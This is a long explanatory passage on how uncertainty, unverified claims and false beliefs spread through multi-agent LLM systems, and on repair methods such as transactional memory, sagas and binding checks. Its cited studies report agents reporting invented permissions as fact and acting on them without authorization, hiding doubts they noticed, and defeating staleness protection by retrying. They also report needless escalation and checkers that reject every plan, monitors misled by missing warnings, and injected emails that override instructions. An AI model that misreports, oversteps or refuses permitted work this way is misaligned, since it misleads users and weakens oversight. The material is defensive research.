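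*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models were less overconfident about an earlier model's output when they also received a signal of that model's uncertainty. In tests with a small model, Qwen-1.5B, on trivia questions, signals taken from the model's hidden states worked better than a score or a written explanation. However, hidden states are hard for people to interpret, and many companies use models whose internals they cannot access, so most developers will have to rely on written labels.

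Each claim should also have its own label. If a note lists three facts and ends with "unverified", the reader can't tell whether the word applies to all three or only to the last. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that a hand-off can preserve an uncertainty value but lose the link to what it describes.

### The weakest-premise rule

A conclusion is no better verified than its weakest premise. If the support agent has verified the purchase date but not the returns policy, its conclusion that order 841 qualifies for a refund is unverified.

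Kenneth Biba's 1977 model of computer security has similar rules. It gives every program and piece of data an integrity level, meaning how far it can be trusted. Under the strict version, a program may not read data below its own level or change data above it. A looser version, the low-water mark, lets the program read less trustworthy data but lowers the program's level to match. The program then can't change anything above its new level. An agent's situation is similar, because a doubtful note may influence anything the agent writes after reading it.

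The drawback of the rule is that almost everything soon counts as unverified. Suppose 95% of the facts available to an agent are verified, and each conclusion depends on 20 of them chosen at random. Only 36% of the conclusions would depend only on verified facts. If each conclusion depended on 50 facts, the share would be 8%. When nearly every note has the same warning, the warning doesn't help anyone decide what to check.

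Agents can reduce this burden by tracing each conclusion only to the premises it needs, rather than to everything they read. They can also check a conclusion directly. If the billing team confirms that order 841 qualifies, it no longer matters whether the support agent verified the policy.

The rule describes how well someone has checked a conclusion, not how likely the conclusion is to be true. If a conclusion needs ten independent premises and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Giving the conclusion the weakest premise's score of 95% would overstate its reliability.

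### How doubt disappears between models

Agents usually express doubt in ordinary words such as "probably" or "not yet confirmed", and these words often disappear when another model relays the text. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass a news article along 100 chains of 100 relays each, and tracked 26 details. Each relay received only the previous version and an instruction to share the important parts. The name of the city always survived, but hedges had a half-life of one relay. This rate is rough because the article contained only two hedges, and the instruction encouraged the model to leave things out.

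Relaying a text can also make it sound less certain. In a second experiment, the researchers wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a certainty scale from 0 to 10, the versions began between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 relays all of them were close to 4.4. Readers could therefore learn almost nothing from the final wording about how certain the original had been, which is a reason to label verified facts as well as unverified ones.

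In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) studied shorter hand-offs. The original notes included a requester's claim that an action was authorized and a statement that nobody had verified it. Models writing summaries stated the claim as fact in 10% to 13% of 60 outputs. Models compressing notes for storage in memory did so in 36% to 90% of outputs, depending on the model. All five compressors were small open models, so stronger models may do better.

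Some outputs kept the warning but moved it away from the claim. For example, they said the action was authorized, then added at the end that verification was not available. Hu found that models acting as safety monitors generally approved risky actions more often when the warning was missing, and that keeping the words somewhere in the note did not reliably restore their caution.

Commercial memory software can cause the same loss. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations for later use. Both recorded a casual remark that Alice had become an administrator as an unqualified fact with a date attached, whichever of five wordings the speaker used. A simpler store that saved the original words kept the speaker's doubt.

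This can cause errors even if the remark was true at first. In another test, Alice had been an administrator but lost the role in a conversation that the software never received. Both products kept the old fact without marking it as possibly out of date. When the correction was part of the same conversation, both updated the record.

These experiments started with an uncertain claim, so they don't show how often ordinary summaries contain this kind of error. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) examined the summaries that long-running agents write to replace most of their own history. For two open models, 0.1% and 1.3% of the summaries included a permission that the record did not support, and 1.2% and 2.4% included an unsupported restriction. The true rates could be higher because AI readers checked only the summaries that a set of rules had flagged.

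Even a rare false approval matters if an agent acts on it. When Chu replaced false approvals with neutral text and reran the next agent, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set of 48 runs, they fell less, from 17 to 11. Chu chose the first comparison after the main experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

An agent may also notice a problem and not mention it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that agents sometimes questioned a tool's result in their reasoning, then passed it to the user without a warning. If software shares only the final answer, the next agent won't see that doubt.

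### Whether models act differently on labelled text

Kwon also tested whether an "unverified" tag would make agents more careful. Five models had to grant access, deny it or escalate the request. In one set of tests, the agent's memory recorded more access than the employee really had. In another, the memory was correct, so every escalation was unnecessary.

| Model | Wrongly granted access, no tag | Wrongly granted access, "unverified" tag | Needless escalations, "unverified" tag |
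|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The tag made the two Claude models more careful, but they also escalated many requests they should have decided. It had little or no effect on the other models' wrong decisions. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory stopped all the wrong grants, but every model then escalated every request, even when the memory was correct.

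The models responded more to how confident a statement sounded than to where it came from. A false memory attributed to an official system was as persuasive as a plain statement. The word "probably" made the models more cautious, but "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five. GPT-5.4, which Kwon tested separately, almost always took "reportedly" into account, so newer models may handle such wording better.

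Kwon tried two remedies. Instructing mem0 to preserve the speaker's doubt reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10% but raised escalations from 35% to 70%. Letting the agent look up the employee in a directory worked better, and the three models tested this way made every decision correctly without escalating any. The directory was always right, which a real one may not be, but the result suggests that a label is most useful when it leads the agent to an independent check.

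*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* similarly found that labels describing a source's reliability helped only partly in web searches. Prompting agents to verify results made them accept fewer wrong ones and had little effect on accuracy when the results were correct.

### Labels enforced by software

Software can enforce a label even if the model ignores it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes marking sensitive data when an agent reads it, then blocking any tool call that would send the marked data to an unauthorized destination. A gate could treat unverified data the same way, for example by letting the second agent draft a refund but not pay it. Hu also recommends storing the status in a separate field attached to the claim, where a monitor can read it directly, but did not build or test such a system.

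Li and colleagues built MemTX for the memory that agents share, which Cordon leaves unprotected. MemTX separates writing a record from accepting it as a basis for action. A record can move through five states: raw, tentative, validated, committed and action-safe. MemTX can also quarantine a record that fails a check, replace it with a newer one or revoke it permanently.

In the refund example, the process works like this:

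1. **Open a transaction.** The software running the agents assigns a risk level to the task, which determines which records the agent may see. MemTX takes a snapshot of those records. The agent can't choose a lower risk level to avoid the rules.
2. **Write a draft.** The support agent records that order 841 is eligible for a refund and names the lookup result as its source. The record is tentative, and agents that read only committed records can't see it.
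3. **Check the draft.** MemTX applies four checks before committing it. The agent must be at least 60% confident, unless the source is highly trusted. The information must not have expired. It must not conflict with another record in a way that the rules forbid. Nothing it was derived from may be awaiting withdrawal.
4. **Control the action.** If the second agent tries to pay the refund while the draft is still tentative, MemTX blocks the call and explains why. Once the draft commits or the agent abandons it, the agent can try again.
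5. **Repair the records.** If the lookup result proves wrong, MemTX revokes the belief and any beliefs derived from it. It quarantines summaries and customer profiles so that an agent can rebuild them from other sources. If the refund has already gone out, MemTX records it as an irreversible effect that escaped.

The conflict check depends on timing. Suppose the support agent opens its transaction at 2:00, and a billing agent commits a record at 2:10 marking the order ineligible. MemTX rejects the support agent's later write, even if its source normally has more authority. If the billing record was already there at 2:00, the source with more authority prevails, and a tie between two sources goes to the user.

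MemTX's repair step records that a reversible action needs compensating but does not carry out the compensation. It also follows only the links that agents have logged. Databases have a related procedure, the cascading abort, in which undoing one transaction forces the system to undo others that used its data.

MemTX can commit a record without verifying it. The first check accepts the agent's own confidence, and removing that check changed none of the safety results in scripted tests. The conflict check can catch an error only if another record contradicts it, so if the lookup tool gives a wrong answer and nothing else in memory mentions order 841, MemTX can commit the error. A company using MemTX for refunds would still need to check eligibility independently.

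### Tests of MemTX

Li and colleagues wrote 90 test cases about problems such as wrong tool results, late updates and the use of unfinished drafts. Sixty were traps, and 30 were legitimate tasks that a system would fail if it blocked everything. They wrote another 56 cases that combined several problems, of which 40 were traps and 16 were legitimate tasks. They compared MemTX with eight other systems, including versions of Cordon, using five models. The table shows how often the agents completed the tasks correctly.

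| Model | 90 cases: MemTX | 90 cases: best other system | 56 harder cases: MemTX | 56 harder cases: best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

MemTX did best with four of the five models on the 90 cases. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, it was statistically tied with a version of Cordon that the researchers had modified to revoke beliefs, with a difference of two cases. On the harder cases, MemTX had a clear lead with GPT-5.5.

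The researchers also ran 24 simulated refund tasks to see whether wrong beliefs led to irreversible actions. With MemTX, they never did for any of the five models. With the other systems, 12.5% to 50% of tasks ended in harm, including 25% for the system that had tied with MemTX on GPT-5.5. This difference matters more than the tie because a wrong refund does more damage than an unfinished task.

MemTX achieved this while still allowing between 93% and 98% of legitimate actions in the 90 cases, about the same as the other systems. However, Li and colleagues designed the tests around the failures that MemTX is meant to prevent, so the results don't show how much harm it would prevent in ordinary use.

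In transactions marked as having outside effects, MemTX applies a stricter form of the gate, which allows an irreversible call only if the agent's snapshot contains at least one action-safe record. The main results also leave out this requirement, because the main tests with models used only low-risk and medium-risk transactions.

In additional tests, the researchers marked every transaction as having outside effects. When the stored records were already action-safe, the results hardly changed for four of the models. When they weren't, the agents completed 13 to 17 fewer of the 56 harder cases, because this stricter setting hid records they needed.

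Even the stricter gate does not check whether the facts behind a particular action are safe to use. One action-safe record about anything is enough, so a record of another customer's address could satisfy the requirement for a refund on order 841. To protect the refund, the gate would have to check the facts the refund depends on.

### Copied content and repeated attempts

Two failures in the harder tests show what labels like these can miss. In one group of cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on the summary. Every system failed all of these cases with every model.

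MemTX can block such a summary if the agent names the private record as its source. GPT-5.5 copied the record's content without naming the record, so MemTX could not trace the summary back to it. An "unverified" label could be lost in the same way. If the second agent retypes "order 841 is eligible" as a new note without citing the lookup result, the weakest-premise rule has no premise to apply to. The repair step would also miss the note if the lookup later proved wrong.

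Software could record everything the agent reads and treat each new note as derived from all of it, rather than relying on the agent to name its sources. This would catch the copied note but bring back the main drawback of the low-water mark, since one doubtful document would make everything the agent wrote afterwards count as doubtful. A company could accept that drawback for irreversible actions, where an unnecessary check is better than a wrong payment, and for drafts rely on the sources the agent states. Li and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and they describe making provenance follow content as an open problem.

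The other failure occurred when an agent tried again after MemTX had rejected an outdated write. Suppose the support agent's 2:00 reading shows that the order is eligible, and the billing agent commits a correction at 2:10. MemTX rejects the support agent's first attempt because the correction arrived after the support agent's transaction began. At 2:15 the support agent opens a new transaction and submits the same reading. The new transaction's snapshot includes the correction, so MemTX no longer treats the reading as outdated. If the reading's source has more authority than the correction's, the reading replaces the correction.

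With three of the five models, such retries defeated the staleness protection in every system. Developers could prevent this by having the software attach the time of the original reading to the claim and keep that time unchanged through every retry. MemTX could then detect at 2:15 that the support agent's information dates from 2:00 and is older than the correction. The claim should get a new time only when the agent looks up the order again.

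## Repairing the damage when a belief proves false

Suppose an agent reads in an old email that a conference starts on 10 June. It books a hotel, adds the dates to the traveller's calendar, emails the itinerary to a colleague and starts looking for flights. Then it finds the organizer's website, which gives the date as 17 June. Correcting the date in the agent's memory does nothing about the hotel, the calendar or the colleague. The agent still has to:

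1. **Stop** the flight search and any other step that relies on the old date.
2. **Trace** everything it derived from that date.
3. **Restore** what it can put back exactly, such as the calendar.
4. **Offset** what it can't restore, by cancelling the hotel room and accepting any fee.
5. **Report** what remains, including the fee and the wrong itinerary.
6. **Retry** with the right date, without repeating anything that has already taken effect.

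The agent can reorder the middle steps if one is urgent, for example if free cancellation ends in ten minutes. But cancelling the room also assumes that the website is right. If the agent has misread the website, it will pay a fee to give up the right room. It can stop work at once, but it should confirm the new date before it cancels anything it might not get back.

### Cascading aborts and recoverable schedules

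A false belief can affect work that never used it directly. Suppose a third transaction joins the provisional payment and the loan in the bank example:

1. The payment adds $100 to Bob's balance.
2. The loan program reads the new balance and approves a loan.
3. A card program reads the loan approval and lowers Bob's credit limit.

If the payment rolls back, the database also has to roll back the loan approval, and then the new credit limit. Database engineers call this a cascading abort. The card program never read Bob's balance, but it relied on the loan approval, which was based on that balance.

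The cascade works only while all three transactions are provisional. If the loan approval has already committed, the database can't roll it back, even though the payment it relied on has been undone. To avoid this, a transaction should commit only after every transaction whose data it read has committed. An order of events that follows this rule is called a recoverable schedule. In the example, the payment must commit before the loan approval, and the approval before the credit limit.

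Recoverable schedules can still produce long cascades of rollbacks. A database can prevent them by letting programs read only committed data, but then the loan program has to wait for the payment to commit.

Under the same rule, an agent may draft a refund from an unverified note but not pay it. Sherlock's rollback also depends on the later steps being provisional. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) describes DART, a system that decides whether a rollback is still acceptable when other agents have already committed work.

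### Sagas

Keeping everything provisional until the end is impractical for a job that takes hours. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, noted that long transactions tie up a database and delay shorter ones. They proposed splitting a long job into a series of smaller transactions, which they called a saga. Each transaction commits as soon as it finishes and has a compensating transaction that can offset it. The database guarantees that either the whole saga completes or compensating transactions offset the part that ran.

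The compensating steps run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the fourth step fails, the system offsets the third, then the second, then the first.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this to groups of agents. One of their examples is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a budget of $5,000. Suppose the bookings have these terms:

| Step | Booking | Compensating step | Money lost |
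|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight to Berlin | Cancel within 24 hours | $0 |
| 2 | Berlin hotel | Cancel and pay the fee | $60 |
| 3 | Train to Cologne | Return the ticket | $0 |
| 4 | Cologne hotel | Cancel | $0 |
| 5 | Flight home | None needed, because the booking failed | $0 |

When the flight home turns out to be full, the agent cancels the Cologne hotel, the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, in that order. The traveller has no trip and has lost $60 to the Berlin hotel's cancellation fee. If the agent had booked the Berlin hotel last, it would have found out that the flight was full before risking the fee.

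The hotel also had a room off the market for a while and may have turned another guest away. Because each step of a saga takes effect immediately, other people can react to it before the saga finishes, and the compensating step doesn't reverse their reactions.

The agent may not need to cancel everything. If there is a seat home a day later, it can add a night in Cologne and keep the other bookings. SagaLLM records which bookings depend on which, so it can replan only the affected part. Zhai and colleagues instead went back to the first conflict. This method needs no such record, but it may cancel a booking unrelated to the conflict.

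### Sagas in agent systems

In Chang and Geng's experiments, agents revised schedules but did not book or cancel anything. In one, friends had to reach a wedding by 3:00 p.m., and at 1:00 an accident tripled travel times around the airport. The driver, Pat, had already reached the airport at 12:40, but DeepSeek R1's new schedule had Pat leaving for the airport just after 1:00. SagaLLM keeps a permanent log of completed actions so that a new plan has to start from what people have already done.

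Chang and Geng conclude that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, although OpenAI's o1 also got everyone to the wedding on time. They report individual cases from March 2025 without success rates, so the results show a kind of mistake that repair must avoid but don't measure how often SagaLLM prevents it.

Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's list of compensating actions in their customer service simulations. It raised the average score in only 7 of 18 combinations of model and service. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B did worse with it in all three services. These results are weak evidence against SagaLLM itself because the simplified version may have left out parts that matter.

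The evidence is better for *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a group of agents that repairs failing cloud services. STRATUS scores the severity of a failure as a weighted sum of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. One agent then tries a repair of up to 20 commands. If the score is no worse afterwards, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, another agent undoes them, starting with the most recent.

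For example, a software upgrade might raise the score from 15 to 22 while the service is off, then lower it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. If the upgrade installs a faulty version and the score ends at 30, STRATUS undoes the changes and the score returns to 15. It can then try something else without having made the failure worse.

On two sets of simulated cloud failures, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many failures as earlier agents, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. Chen and colleagues attribute its success on complex problems largely to undoing and retrying. But the earlier agents differed from STRATUS in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of undo.

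STRATUS's guarantee also assumes that every undo works perfectly. To make that more likely, the system rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The researchers acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult when a change affects an application's own data or an outside service. Customers may also notice worse service during a failed repair, even if STRATUS later restores it.

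### Truth maintenance

An agent can undo a belief more easily than a booking. Zhai and colleagues note that it can always return to what it believed earlier by cutting its working text back to that point. But this also discards anything true it has learned since.

Jon Doyle's 1979 paper *A Truth Maintenance System* described a more selective method. The system records the reasons for each belief and accepts the belief as long as at least one complete set of reasons holds. When a reason fails, the system withdraws only the beliefs that have no other support.

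Suppose an agent has two reasons to believe that order 841 qualifies for a refund. The customer bought the item less than thirty days ago, and a manager has approved an exception. If the purchase date proves wrong, the agent should still believe that the order qualifies, because the manager's approval is enough. If the manager then withdraws the approval, the agent should drop the belief and check everything that relied on it, such as a draft letter. It should keep the old reasons on file so that it can reinstate the belief if one of them turns out to be right.

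A belief can also depend on the absence of information. An agent may assume that nobody has refunded the order as long as it has no record of a refund. If a record appears, the system automatically withdraws the assumption.

Beliefs must not support each other in a circle. If one agent's note cites a second agent's summary, and the summary cites the note, both may still seem well supported after the original source has proved wrong. To prevent this, a truth maintenance system has to trace support back to something outside the circle.

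### DeepRewind

*DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that search the web and write research reports. The system records which sources support each claim, and which plans and draft passages rely on it. It tries to prevent bad commitments (decisions to accept a claim as a basis for further work) as well as repair them.

Before the agent in DeepRewind commits to a claim, a model gives the commitment three scores from 0 to 1, for how far it would narrow the alternatives, how much information would be lost, and how much work it would take to reverse. DeepRewind averages the scores and multiplies the average by the estimated chance that later research would miss a contradiction. If the resulting risk is above 0.35, it blocks the commitment and the agent has to keep looking. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 average 0.8, and a 50% chance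 of missing a contradiction brings the risk to 0.40, which is high enough to block the commitment.

Once an agent has committed to a conclusion, DeepRewind checks for strong contrary evidence from a reliable source. Suppose an agent has concluded that renewable energy with storage is the best way to run electricity grids without net emissions, and then finds evidence that such grids fail in extreme weather. DeepRewind withdraws the conclusion and marks the draft passage based on it as out of date, but keeps the sources, the findings about cost and the competing case for nuclear power.

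The researchers tested four models on two sets of 100 research tasks, running each task three times. On average, DeepRewind increased the share of expected findings that appeared in the reports by 3.6 percentage points. The share of reported findings that matched the expected ones rose by 3.1 points. Tasks took 14% longer.

Tests with GPT-4o left out blocking, rollback or both to show which part helped. The middle column covers one set of tasks.

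| Version | Expected findings in the report | Commitments that later evidence contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2% | 31.7% |
| Rollback only | 17.8% | 31.2% |
| Blocking only | 19.0% | 14.5% |
| Both | 19.6% | 13.1% |

Blocking helped more than rollback, and adding rollback to blocking gained only another 0.6 points. The last column understates the value of rollback because it counts a contradicted commitment even if the system repaired it. The middle column doesn't have this problem and still favours blocking. At least for research agents, delaying a doubtful conclusion seems to work better than accepting it and repairing the report later.

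### Missing links and failed compensation

DeepRewind sometimes left an outdated passage in place because it had no record that the passage depended on the withdrawn claim. MemTX's repair of derived records has the same weakness. If tracing finds nothing, either nothing depended on the belief or nobody recorded the link. After a serious error, someone should also search files and sent messages for the false fact itself, such as "10 June", though this will miss any conclusion that doesn't repeat the date.

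Compensation can fail too. The hotel's website may be down when the agent tries to cancel, or the agent may be too late. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) lists failure during compensation as a separate kind of fault but doesn't test how agents handle it. An agent should treat the room as booked until the hotel confirms the cancellation, and should pass the problem to a person while there is still time to phone the hotel.

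A change that fails partway can be harder to repair than one that finishes. Sah and colleagues interrupted agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 at different moments in four kinds of work. The table shows how often the agents recovered, counting only tasks they could complete when nothing went wrong.

| When the failure happened | Retry immediately | Check what happened, then retry |
|---|---|---|
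| Before the change | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Partway through | 0% | 25.9% |
| After the change, but before the reply | 43.1% | 75.0% |

Checking made no difference before the change because there was nothing to find. It helped most when the change had finished and only the reply was missing. Partway through the change, it saved only one of the four kinds of work. In one of the other three, Git had left a lock file that blocked further changes, and the agent had no procedure for removing it.

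### Retrying without repeating an effect

A missing reply is dangerous because it looks the same to the agent as a failed request. Suppose an agent renews a $1,200 subscription and the connection drops after the payment goes through. If the agent tries again, it may charge the customer twice.

The usual protection against repeating an action is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent's software attaches to a request. If the server receives the same key again, it returns its earlier reply instead of repeating the action. This works only if the server supports it, and only three of the services in Sah and colleagues' main set of 12 tasks did.

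They tested the same two models on these tasks by letting each change go through and then dropping the reply. When the agents just retried, they duplicated an effect in 58.4% of runs and recovered in only 21.5% of the tasks they could normally do. Adding keys raised recovery to 33.2%. Making all 12 services recognize the keys raised it to 97.2% and eliminated the duplicates. The models stayed the same, so the main obstacle was the services.

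Keys can also fail if the model writes them. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends Bob $500 and then crashes. The software restores the agent to a point before the transfer, so it has no record of the payment. It sends the money again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment. In a simulation using Qwen3-32B, all ten restored runs produced a duplicate, while ten runs without a restore produced none.

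The researchers' proposed solution, ACRFence, keeps a log of irreversible calls outside the agent's memory and uses a second model to compare each new call with that log. If the new call has the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence gives the agent the old reply. Otherwise, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new line of work. The researchers haven't built it yet, and the second model could mistake a new payment for an old one.

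A simpler approach is for the software to create the key when the agent first decides to make a payment, and store it where a restore can't erase it. Every retry of that payment then uses the same key. If the agent changes its decision, for example by booking the hotel for 17 June instead of 10 June, it needs a new key. Otherwise the hotel's server may return the old confirmation.

Developers can't assume that their agent framework prevents an agent from repeating actions. Khan tested five widely used frameworks and found that no two followed the same rules after an interruption. CrewAI repeated completed work, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph avoided repeats after a planned pause but not after a crash. When several processes resumed the same human approval at once, usually all of them carried out the approved action. Khan fixed this by making each process claim the approval in a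 shared record before acting, so that only one could proceed.

When an agent retries a task after acting on a false belief, it should discard the belief but keep a record of the actions that followed from it. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) keeps failed attempts out of the agent's memory and working files, and gives the next attempt only an account of what went wrong. This stops the agent from building on its earlier mistake. But if the agent booked a hotel during the failed attempt, it also needs to know about that booking when it retries, or the traveller may end up with two rooms.

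### People who have already acted

Software cannot roll back what a person has done. By the time the agent discovers the right conference date, the colleague who received the itinerary may have bought a nonrefundable flight. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, but the email is compensable only if the correction arrives before the recipient acts.

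The agent should give the colleague both the wrong date and the right one, and ask what they have already done. A vague message such as "updated itinerary attached" could leave the colleague unaware that the flight is a week early. The agent should also ask the colleague to tell anyone who received a forwarded copy, since its records show only the people it wrote to.

The colleague's loss may grow while the agent works on other repairs, so once the agent has confirmed the new date, it should send the colleague the correction before fixing the calendar.

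## Who should apply the rule and how to test it

The model, the software around it or a person can decide whether an agent's proposed action goes ahead. The model has read the whole conversation, but it makes mistakes and people can mislead it. Software runs its checks every time, but it checks only the conditions that somebody wrote down. A person can judge what the company or the customer would want, but has limited time and attention. Most agents that can spend money or delete data need all three, with different decisions assigned to each.

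### The model's own judgement

A model can judge whether a check is worthwhile if it has the right numbers. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested this with a game in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The agent can choose a box at once or look inside one first, but each look multiplies the value of the prize by a known fraction. Suppose two boxes are left and the fraction is 0.8. One look would reveal where the prize is but reduce it to 80% of its current value, so the agent should choose at once only if it is more than 80% sure of a box.

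Even a small model can apply the rule if it has the probabilities and reasons step by step. Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 94% of 100 games when the researchers gave it the probability for each box. Without those probabilities, it had no way to work out the best strategy and followed it in 23%. With the probabilities but with reasoning turned off, it followed the best strategy in only 20%.

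Outside a game, somebody has to estimate the probabilities. For factual questions, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was and used earlier questions to adjust its stated confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.618 to 0.029. The model then chose whether to answer at once or search first. Its score, which counted correct answers and deducted for searching, rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. Always searching scored 0.213 and never searching scored 0.226.

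In another task, the agent had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test one detail of the format at a time or run its full program right away. The researchers trained one version by rewarding it for correct answers that used few resources. It learned to test first every time, even when tests used a lot of resources compared with running the program. Another version also received estimates of the format based on the file's name. It adapted to the resources that tests and program runs required, and its average score was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the first version.

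These gains are small, and wrong answers in these tasks scored zero but caused no damage. The probabilities also have to come from a more reliable source than the model's stated confidence, which barely separated safe proposals from unsafe ones in the ShiftGuard tests.

### When to question the user

An agent can use the same reasoning to decide when to interrupt somebody. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it then simulates the likely answers and estimates how much they would improve its choice. It asks the most valuable question if that value exceeds the burden on the user, and otherwise acts.

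Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that a customer wants a refund to their card and a 30% chance that they want store credit. The right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth nothing. Acting now is worth 7 on average and acting after the customer answers is worth 10, so asking the customer first adds 3. If the customer could easily switch later, the wrong choice might still be worth 8. Acting now would then be worth 9.4 on average, and asking first would add only 0.6.

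Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition. The two exceptions occurred when the penalty for asking a question was high. The table shows scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mixture of animal guessing and medical diagnosis.

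| Burden of each question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

When the penalty for asking a question was highest, the agent asked questions that were not worth asking. Poor probability estimates may be part of the reason, since the models' estimates were less accurate for medical diagnosis than for animals. The method also assumes that the tenth question annoys a user no more than the first. An agent that talks to the same person all day should probably raise the penalty as it asks more questions.

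### What developers tell their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules because rules fail to anticipate every situation. They favour rules when errors are severe, when the model's judgement may not be sound enough, or when flexibility would let people manipulate it. An irreversible payment based on an unchecked message can meet all three conditions, so by their reasoning it is a good candidate for a fixed rule. They also reject a "refuse-if-in-doubt" approach to helping, and they acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they intend.

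OpenAI's guidance addresses assumptions more directly. In the previous version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to identify actions that are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, ask clarifying questions where appropriate, control side effects, and express uncertainty. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects.

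OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, and this matters more as their actions become more consequential. Under the new version, models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and be truthful about their uncertainty (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in practice. He also objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

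### Checks that run before the action

Software can catch some mistakes without judgement. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a checker for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. It checks that the command is grammatical, that the program exists and that the program accepts the options given. In a test of 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. A check typically took 2.55 milliseconds.

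Every false alarm came from the check on options, which relies on each program's help text and misses options that the text doesn't list clearly. The other two checks caught half of the invalid commands and never flagged a valid one. Althoubi therefore recommends blocking commands that fail those two checks and only warning the agent about suspicious options. Ignoring one especially ambiguous type of option reduced false alarms to 7.0% without missing any more errors.

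A warning is the better response to a doubtful option because invalid commands are probably much rarer in real use than in the test, where they made up four-fifths of the commands. If 20 of an agent's 1,000 commands were invalid, the checker would catch about 19 of them and flag about 69 valid ones, so nearly four in five flags would be false. Althoubi also made the invalid commands by altering valid ones, so a model's own mistakes may be harder or easier to catch.

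Edits to a file can go wrong without producing an error. Suppose an agent reads a program and then asks to replace lines 40 to 52. If someone adds a line near the top before the edit runs, the edit will overwrite the wrong lines and still appear to succeed. In Althoubi's tests, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files after a shift of one line. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time even in an unchanged file, because some functions shared a name.

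An agent can avoid this by quoting the text it wants to replace. If the software can't find that exact text, it reports an error and the agent can read the file again. Exact quotation never caused a silent mistake when the software also refused ambiguous matches. Accepting approximate matches caused silent mistakes in 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits that changed several places at once. Other tools could use the same idea. For example, a request to cancel a booking could include the passenger's name and travel date as well as the booking number, so that the software can reject a mismatch.

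None of these checks can tell whether an action is a good idea. The command that deleted PocketOS's database was valid.

### The case for a binding verdict

A model that has settled on a plan can ignore a checker that only gives advice. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue for putting the check in the software that carries out tool calls. A malicious email might cause a model to disregard its instructions, but the email can't change that software.

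Afoud and Wu tested binding checks with a small Llama model on five questions that each required four linked facts. Two versions of the agent without checks answered none and kept searching until they reached a limit. The version with checks answered four and declined the fifth. This is weak evidence for binding verdicts, because the software also stopped the agent from repeating searches, which alone may explain the difference.

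A binding checker can also be wrong. In another version, a model reviewed the agent's plans and rejected all five because none guaranteed what a search would find, which no plan could do. Afoud and Wu therefore limit the number of rejections. When the agent reaches the limit, it stops and names the check it could not pass.

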